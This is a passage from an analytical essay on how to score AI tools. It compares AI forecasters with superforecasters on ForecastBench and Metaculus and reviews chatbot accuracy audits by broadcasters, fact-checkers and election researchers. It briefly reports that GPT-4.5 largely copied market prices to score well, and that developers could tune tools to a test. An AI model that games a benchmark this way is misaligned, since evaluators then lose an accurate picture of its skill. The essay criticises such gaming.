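Scoring probably helped build trust among professionals. A committee representing ECMWF's member states reviews the scores every year, and in October 2025 it welcomed the centre's information on verification and on the AI models' characteristics as helping users build trust. This is ECMWF's own account, but the committee's members read the scores and can raise doubts with the centre.

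The case is much weaker for the general public. In 2010 The Weather Channel's website had over 41 million visitors a month and was the country's most popular online source of weather information, even though the free official forecasts were more skilful. People may have used the site without trusting it more, since the channel also offered convenience and forecasts for more days ahead. Few viewers could have noticed the small gap in skill. Still, if published scores drove people's choices, the official service would probably have done better.

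According to AlabamaWX's *Ban on Word Tornado Lifted On This Date in 1952*, Finley's superiors thought the panic his tornado forecasts caused did more harm than the tornadoes, and a ban on the word "tornado" followed in 1887. A better skill score would not have answered their objection, which was about what people would do with a forecast, not how accurate it was.

Scoring more plausibly built public trust indirectly, mainly by improving the forecasts rather than by persuading people that they were good. Forecasters learn from their scores where they went wrong, the forecasts improve, and over the years people notice that they are usually about right. Consistent with this, overconfidence of the kind Brier found had largely gone from the official forecasts by 2008, though much of the gain in skill came from better computers and satellites.

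Several conditions made this easier for weather than it is for chatbots that answer questions.

| Condition | Weather forecasts | AI answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People see the outcome within days | Users often never learn whether an answer was right |
| Outcomes | A gauge records whether it rained | Clear for many facts, disputed for causes and policies |
| Shared data | Public observations and archives of past forecasts | Companies hold most conversations privately |
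| Public bodies | Weather services have a duty to forecast and score | Private companies build the tools, and no body has a comparable duty to score them |
| Baseline | The long-run average for the place and season | Nothing as simple or as widely accepted |

Feedback is probably the hardest of these to supply. Shared data would be easier, since it mostly requires cooperation. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that has for two decades let researchers compare forecasts from the world's weather centres. AI companies could contribute to a similar archive, either voluntarily or because they were required to.

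Weather outcomes were sometimes disputed too. Finley complained that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and one critic pointed out that observers had trouble telling tornadoes from other destructive storms. American rain forecasts are easy to score because meteorologists agreed to define rain as at least a hundredth of an inch at a particular station within stated hours. Evaluators of AI could settle in advance what counts as a correct answer for many more questions than they do now. They can already score AI forecasts of political and economic events against what happened. But most chatbot answers don't state a probability, so nobody can draw a reliability diagram for them, and readers can't tell a "yes" that means 99% from one that means 28%.

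## Scored forecasts by AI systems

Some AI systems state probabilities, and two public projects compare them with the best human forecasters. In 2026 the top systems became about as accurate as those forecasters on the projects' questions, most of which have clear answers within months. This is the kind of track record Goldman recommended, but it covers only a narrow part of what people ask sensemaking tools.

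### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on events that have not happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the procedure. Every two weeks the organisers release 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from published figures such as share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia tables. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half, the "market questions", come from websites where people bet on events or pool their forecasts. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

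*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only future events because nobody can be sure exactly where a model's training data ends. Entrants to its main leaderboard see the latest figure for each dataset question and the website's own probability for each market question, usually as they stood ten days before the deadline. That probability is called the market price, because the price of a bet that pays $1 if an event happens can be read as the event's probability. The organisers score the forecasts as the outcomes arrive.

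Forecasts are scored with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Entrants answer different questions, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the deadline day. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers fit a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and a question counts as hard if good forecasters did badly on it.

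They then add back the average difficulty of all the questions, and convert the result into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Perfect foresight earns 100%, and a forecaster who always answers 50% earns 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, gives the figures needed to follow the superforecasters' market score from start to finish. (Superforecasters are people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.)

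| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score on 57 market questions | 0.0830 |
| Subtract the market's score on the same questions (0.1003) | −0.0173 |
| Add the average difficulty of all market questions (0.0769) | 0.0596 |
| Convert to the Brier Index | 75.6% |

The average difficulty changes as questions resolve, and the index changes with it, so only scores from the same date are comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although none of their forecasts had changed.

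The index also has a small theoretical flaw, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds acknowledged in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* after readers pointed it out. On a single question, it penalises the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. This incentive nearly disappears over hundreds of questions.

### Likely parity in July 2026

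ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Those scores stayed ahead of every AI system's for almost two years.

| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | 71.5% | 68.2% |
| Early 2026 | All | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| April 2026 | Market only | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| August 2026 | Market only | 75.6% | 76.6% |

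The October figures are converted from Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101. In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line projected that AI models would match superforecasters in May 2027. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July, about ten months ahead of that date.

The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would make it look at least this much worse about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

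That is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't strongly support equality either. The institute also cautioned that the comparison relies on extrapolating from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time, and that the wide margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead. The institute planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

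### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has people and bots answer the same questions in the same weeks. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 comparison. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site and gave them three days for each question, which they could discuss. The bots, mostly built by outside developers, had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, so that a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions that counted. It then combined each team's forecasts.

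The comparison uses the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / human team's probability).

If the bots give an event a 70% chance, the humans give it 80%, and it happens, the bots score −13. An average score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
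|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the last gap, and the last interval in the table follows from that value. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large almost every time. But the interval is wide, so either team could still be several points better.

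The best bots scored better as a team than individually. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a bot picked at random would forecast much worse than the headline result suggests.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, gives the summer contest's leaderboard on 20 August, with AI systems first, fourth and fifth. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's October 2026 article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

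Luck can greatly affect results over fifty questions, and rankings in open contests can make a mediocre forecaster look good. One of Metaculus' own bots, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple prompt, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### Was it a fair race?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the parity claim is premature. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts made in 2024 by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. The company's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people answered each question, while even a basic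 commercial job would use at least 16.

The comparison also favours people in one way. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, and crowds usually forecast better than their individual members. People have less of this advantage over Cassi's system, which pools several models. Metaculus answers the objection better, because its professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could talk to each other. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark current and cited the professionals' large lead. That lead was about 20 points in mid-2025 but had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

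Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is stronger. Machines ought to do well on dataset questions, which mostly require looking up a series and working out how often it moves. The institute agrees that market questions are in some ways a better test of judgement, but some of those resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Metaculus' spring results are consistent with the complaint. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence at most. Good Judgment says AI has not matched its forecasters in client work either, though it gives no scores and calls the sample small.

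Superforecasters have also worried about the number of attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* includes one who expected some AI entry to pass the human mark eventually by chance. If 20 systems each have a 5% chance of a lucky pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August 2026. Luck is a less convincing explanation when systems from several developers approach the mark together. Metaculus' method of choosing its team also removes most of the problem.

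### The price of copying

A forecaster on ForecastBench can do well on market questions by repeating the market price. In 2025, GPT-4.5 came close to just repeating it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and 26 of 122 were exact copies.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted every market price unchanged would have scored 70.9% in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. In a stricter test with 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This test is somewhat unfair to the entrants because it uses the price on the deadline day, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price they saw, although Dominus describes the two as the same. The count of 204 uses the older price and avoids this problem.

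Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to passing, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who entered once. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled that system out for its high rank on market questions, and many of the same outcomes went into both rankings.

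Market prices are free, and most questions people bring to a chatbot have no market, so copied prices are of limited use even to a user who only wants a good number and may not care whether it was copied. The institute's test models, which had no access to news, scored 68.1% on market questions when they were given the price and 51.5% when they were not. The second score is barely better than answering 50% every time.

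Stronger systems also rely on market prices. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that an earlier Cassi system had a model reconsider any forecast that differed greatly from the market, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. This is sensible, and the superforecasters saw prices too, but it means that a high score on market questions partly measures the skill of the people who set the prices.

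### Tests on the past, and missing losers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that live tests can take months or years. Testing a system on past events is faster, but information about the outcome can leak into the test. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a web search may return a page that somebody updated after the event.

FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, gives its systems a frozen copy of the web and 2,386 questions with known answers. The frozen copy keeps later web pages out, but it cannot remove anything the model learned in training. FutureSearch's own system ranks first on this benchmark. The ranking might be deserved, but a customer should give it less weight than a result from a live contest that somebody else ran.

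Founders of forecasting startups have also claimed large profits on prediction markets, but such profits can come from luck. If 100 firms had no skill and each had an even chance of making money in any year, about 12 would make money three years in a row, and those are the ones the public would hear about. Public leaderboards reduce this problem but don't remove it. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so a firm could enter several systems and put its name only on the one that did well.

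### How many questions are enough

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is truly 0.01 better on average. From question to question, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none. The number of questions needed is

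n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784,

or about 780. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A gap of 0.02 needs only about 200 questions, while a gap of 0.005 needs more than 3,100.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Five questions about oil prices in the same month may all depend on one event. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs three times as many questions, or about 2,350. ForecastBench's 500 questions a round therefore provide less information than 500 independent questions would, especially as entrants may forecast the same dataset question for up to eight different dates.

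The superforecasters' record on market questions is small, at 57 questions. On Dominus' figures, Cassi's adjusted score was better than theirs by about 0.005, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 0.024 either way. Cassi's system could therefore be about 0.029 ahead of the superforecasters or about 0.019 behind them, which is almost as far behind as GPT-4.5 was in October 2025 (0.020). The superforecasters' record on dataset questions is larger, at 521, and the evidence for parity is stronger there.

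### From good forecasts to good reasoning

Even passing a large enough test would not show that a system reasons reliably in general. That conclusion depends on several more assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

Skill at short-run questions may not carry over to long-run ones. ForecastBench includes questions that look ten years ahead, but most of the questions resolved so far are short-run. Metaculus tells its bots, in its standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice over three months, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved "no", but many slow changes can add up over ten years. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI itself every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the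 Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one by November.

People making decisions also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually as AI gets smarter. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, because nobody can grade the forecast if the city doesn't cut the budget.

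A correct conditional forecast may still mislead, because a condition can predict an outcome without causing it. In Alexander's example, a party tends to win elections when the economy is already bad, so its victory predicts a bad economy even if its policies do no harm. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody yet knows how well results from the game will apply to real policies.

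A good Brier score doesn't show that the explanation attached to a forecast is the reason for it, because Brier scores measure only the accuracy of the number. xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts, so no single chain of reasoning produced the answer. GPT-4.5 could have written a thoughtful essay about India and Pakistan and then copied the market price. One partial test is to change a fact that is decisive according to the explanation and see whether the forecast changes. Human experts also rationalise, but people who rely on an AI's explanation to understand a situation need more than evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

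Finally, judging a tool by its tournament record assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. This is nearly true when few people act on them, but it becomes less true as a tool gains public trust. For example, a bank's chance of collapse might be 10% if a trusted tool forecasts 0% and 90% if it forecasts 100%, rising linearly in between. A forecast of 50% makes the chance 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 100% makes depositors panic and raises the chance to 90%, which improves the expected score to 0.10. Brier's proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score no longer holds, because the forecast changes the chance of the event. A developer who selected tools purely on their scores could favour one that causes bank runs.

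### What a forecasting credential should require

Forecasting scores are still among the better evidence available about AI tools, and four rules would make them more useful to the public.

Developers should register their forecasts, the questions and the scoring rule with an outside body before the outcomes are known. ForecastBench and Metaculus both collect forecasts in advance, which is the best protection against leaked answers.

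**Every forecast should count.** A developer should declare all the systems it enters and publish all their results. There should also be a rule for skipped questions, so that a system can't avoid the hard ones. ForecastBench treats a missing forecast as a forecast of 50%, and Metaculus ranks individual bots by total points, so a good bot gives up points by skipping questions.

**A credential should apply to a fixed model version.** Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season, which is fine for finding the best team, but the final score may then combine results from several systems. Its in-house bots stay the same all season, and its *FutureEval* includes a separate leaderboard that tests major models on a fixed prompt. The credential should also cover the product people use. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the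 specialised forecasters, so a prize won by a specialised system is weak evidence of how well the chatbot forecasts.

A score should be reported with a baseline, which is the score a simple alternative would have received on the same questions. The alternative could be copying the market price or using the long-run frequency of similar events. Dominus suggests that ForecastBench draw a line on its leaderboard at the score for copying the market price. Adding the line would take almost no work.

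A credential that followed these rules might read: "Version 3.1 made 800 registered forecasts about economics and politics, none more than six months ahead, and its Brier score was 0.01 better than the market price." A user could tell from this, but not from a label like "superhuman forecaster", that the record doesn't cover a question about 2040 or about their own health.

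## Independent accuracy checks of AI answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot already have an answer that someone could look up, so the chatbot's accuracy can be checked without waiting for events, as forecasters have to. In an accuracy audit, an outside organization asks ordinary questions of the tools the public uses, and people grade the answers. Audits in 2025 and 2026 reported failure rates from 6% to 90%. Most of them tested the same few chatbots, so much of the difference must come from what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

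### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits together with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and did not try to pick hard ones. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to questions that some broadcasters added.

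They graded each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy**, including whether direct quotes match the source.
- **Sourcing**, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims.
- **Opinion and fact**, meaning whether the answer keeps them apart.
- **Editorialisation**, meaning whether the answer adds a view and attributes it to the broadcaster.
- **Context**, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

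Journalists rated answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotes |
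|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its poor sourcing, although it made the fewest significant factual errors. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made an attribution, such as "according to Radio France", that was wrong or impossible to verify. The EBU acknowledges that the test may have encouraged these problems, because the journalists began every question with an instruction like "Use Radio France sources where possible." Few ordinary users write that. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

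Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that named Francis as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

The journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. Each broadcaster's project team then rechecked every issue a journalist had called significant, and a central team reviewed the data again. These checks were better suited to removing unfair complaints than to finding errors the journalists had missed.

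The BBC had graded the same four assistants once before, in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC graded, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The 14-point drop in significant issues, give or take 8 points, is probably real, but the 6-point drop in accuracy problems, give or take 7, could be due to chance.

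The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, which probably made the second round's results look worse. But it had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which the assistants handle less well. That would have made the second round's results look better.

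### Asking the same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the first report from a benchmark that tests chatbots daily. For ten weeks, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff graded the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

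The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation about the most sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave outdated figures as current. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied across the whole country, which could mislead someone in Scotland about their entitlements.

Results were worse in an earlier trial. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in total. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a claim that is already fooling people is a harder test than a routine question.

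How much can 22 questions show? For a failure rate p measured on n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a rate of 45%, the margin is about 2 points with 3,000 answers and about 21 points with 22. Ten weeks of daily questions produce 22 × 70 = 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which would seem to reduce the margin to 2.5 points. But a chatbot that gets the voter ID rules wrong on Monday will probably get them wrong on Tuesday too, so Tuesday's answer adds little. If there are k answers to each question and the correlation between them is r, then

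effective number of answers = actual number / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 answers provide as much information as about 43 independent ones, and the margin of error is 15 percentage points. Repeating the same questions for years would not raise that number above 44. If the chatbot gave the same answers every day, the number would be 22.

The broadcasters' study has a milder form of the same problem, because it collected about 90 answers to each of its 30 questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of even 0.05, the 2,709 answers would give only as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4 points instead of 2.

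Repeating a question is a good way to test consistency. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while ten weeks of daily tests would almost certainly catch it. Daily tests can also show roughly when a chatbot changed. To learn how accurate it is in general, an auditor would do better to ask 1,540 different questions once each.

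Neither margin covers the possibility that the questions are unrepresentative. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of the assistants' answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant issues, compared with 48% of their answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have changed the EBU's headline figure substantially.

The wording of a question also affects the accuracy of the answer. In a BMJ Open medical audit of five chatbots, graders found half of the answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 answers the graders considered highly problematic.

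### When and where to vote

Voting rules make good audit questions because official answers exist and a mistake can keep someone from voting. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the firm Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

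Error rates varied widely around the 13.9% average. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%. A voter who read only the overall average would have trusted Claude far too much and some other tools too little.

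Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an interface meant for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had checked internally and found Claude's answers there similar to those on the website, but outsiders can't verify this. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", but it seems to have meant a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

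### What counts as a failure

Other auditors tested chatbots on American elections in 2026, and their headlines look very inconsistent. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another for TIME. For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country.

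| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Study described by Nix, September | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Did not name the voter's congressional district | 48% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
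| Innovating for the Public Good, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Forum AI's two figures come from the same election answers, and so do the last two in the table. An auditor can more than double the failure rate by widening the definition of failure. Biased sources are a real fault, so a broad definition isn't dishonest, but readers who see "90%" will probably assume the chatbots got nine facts in ten wrong.

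The definition can also change which tool ranks first. The British consumer group Which? scored chatbots on questions about money and consumer matters. Gemini came first for accuracy with 67%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last with 58%. The EBU's headline result, however, put Gemini last. Different questions and dates may partly explain this, but Gemini also did comparatively well on factual accuracy in the EBU's own data.

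### Which version answered

Auditors also have to decide which version of a product to test. The EBU tested the free versions because most people use them. That is the right choice for measuring the public's experience, but the results are less useful to paying customers. Companies and governments that build their own services on a model often use a cheaper one. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on an Open Data Institute test that included two such models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave many correct answers but varied a lot in quality. This finding is useful to a council planning a chatbot for residents, but it would be unfair to judge Anthropic's or Google's best models by it.

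The developer interface lets auditors send thousands of questions automatically, but the same model may answer differently on the public website, which can add web search and its own standing instructions. Auditors who tested models on election questions in 2024 acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that the answers sometimes differ. Full Fact used the developer interface for its trial on false claims, and after contact with Google it reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked them. The website may have been better all along, or Google may have fixed something in the meantime. A simple precaution is to enter a random hundred of the questions on the website by hand and publish both sets of answers.

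People using the same website may see different things. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by MIT researchers, who think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy. An audit from a fresh account could miss faults that appear only when a chatbot knows something about the user.

### Who did the grading

In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each evaluation covered only about 118 answers, so some spread is normal. But if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, chance would typically have produced rates from about 36% to 54% across the 23 evaluations (the Finnish broadcaster did two, one in each of two languages). The EBU accepts that the assistants probably did worse in some languages and that some journalists probably graded more harshly.

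Auditors can separate these explanations by having two people grade the same answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose two graders each flag 45% of answers and agree on 80% of them. Flagging at random, they would agree 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of the time, so

kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.60.

Agreement of 80% between graders is less impressive than it sounds once it is corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The EBU briefed its graders carefully, with worked examples, but its report doesn't give an agreement rate. The four broadcasters that graded answers in English could have swapped about a hundred of them to see whose standards were stricter. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that its 2024 election test counted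 an answer as inaccurate only if a majority of its testers said so, which limits the influence of any single harsh grader.

Grading mistakes matter more as tools improve. If 10% of answers are bad, and graders catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, the audit will report that 12.5% are bad, and more than a third of the flagged answers will be good.

Graders can also have a stake in the result. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) adds that EBU members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism among them, but the journalists still knew they were grading AI.

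This doesn't make the study wrong. Anyone can check that Francis was no longer pope, and the 20% figure for accuracy depends less on the broadcasters' interests than the figures for sourcing and editorialisation do. Auditors without a commercial stake can have other interests. The States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials, reports in *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time. It encourages voters to use state websites instead.

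### How long a result lasts

By the time the EBU published its results on 22 October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind free ChatGPT during the test, with a version of GPT-5. Some audits take much longer to appear. The BMJ Open team collected the chatbots' answers in February 2025, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, and published its study in 2026.

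The 45% figure therefore measures free chatbots in mid-2025, and it may be far from today's rate. In the BBC's own set of answers, the rate of significant issues fell by about a quarter in six months. If that pace had continued for another 18 months, the BBC's 37% would now be about 14%, but if progress had stopped, it would still be 37%. We can't tell from the study which is closer. The rate needs to be measured repeatedly, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

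An audit result strictly applies only until the company changes the model, its instructions or its search system. After that, it is still a reasonable first guess, especially if earlier updates barely changed the results, but someone needs to run the test again. About 200 independent questions per round give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% with the same probability takes about 1,100 questions, so audits will become more expensive as tools get better. Human grading is already slow, and the EBU's journalists said that thoroughly checking a single answer could take hours. Auditors also need to keep some questions secret so that developers can't tune their tools to the test.

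### Compared with what?

These failure rates don't show whether people would do better without the chatbot. A chatbot that gets deadlines wrong 13.9% of the time would be an improvement if voters using a search engine got them wrong 20% of the time, but voters would do better to search if that rate were 2%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check online information, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

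The EBU concedes that all news organisations sometimes make the kinds of errors it was looking for, though it points out that they have procedures for correcting them. It did not grade any broadcaster's own articles on the same five criteria. The error rate for news articles would surely be below 45%, but it might not be zero, particularly on context.

An auditor could supply the missing baseline by giving the same questions to people with a search engine and ten minutes for each, then mixing their answers with the chatbots' before grading. Hiding which answers came from chatbots would also help prevent graders with a stake in the result from marking those answers down. Graders might still recognise the chatbots' style, so an editor could first put all the answers into the same plain format.

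## Tests designed to make a tool fail

Ordinary accuracy audits sample the questions people usually ask. The resulting average says little about how a tool behaves when someone wants it to mislead, because that person can choose the questions. Suppose Tool C errs on 5% of questions of every kind. Tool D errs on 60% of questions about stories that only propagandists have covered, which make up 2% of what people ask, and on 1% of everything else. Tool D's overall error rate is

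0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.2%,

so an ordinary audit would rank it above Tool C. A propagandist would still prefer the public to use Tool D, because it will usually repeat a story that the propagandist has invented.

Adversarial tests target a tool's weak spots, so their failure rates do not show how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

Passing such a test proves less than failing it. If 50 ways of wording a question each have an independent 5% chance of getting a tool to repeat a falsehood, someone who tries all 50 will get it to do so at least once 92% of the time. A tester who tries only five will find nothing 77% of the time.

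### Fifteen false stories

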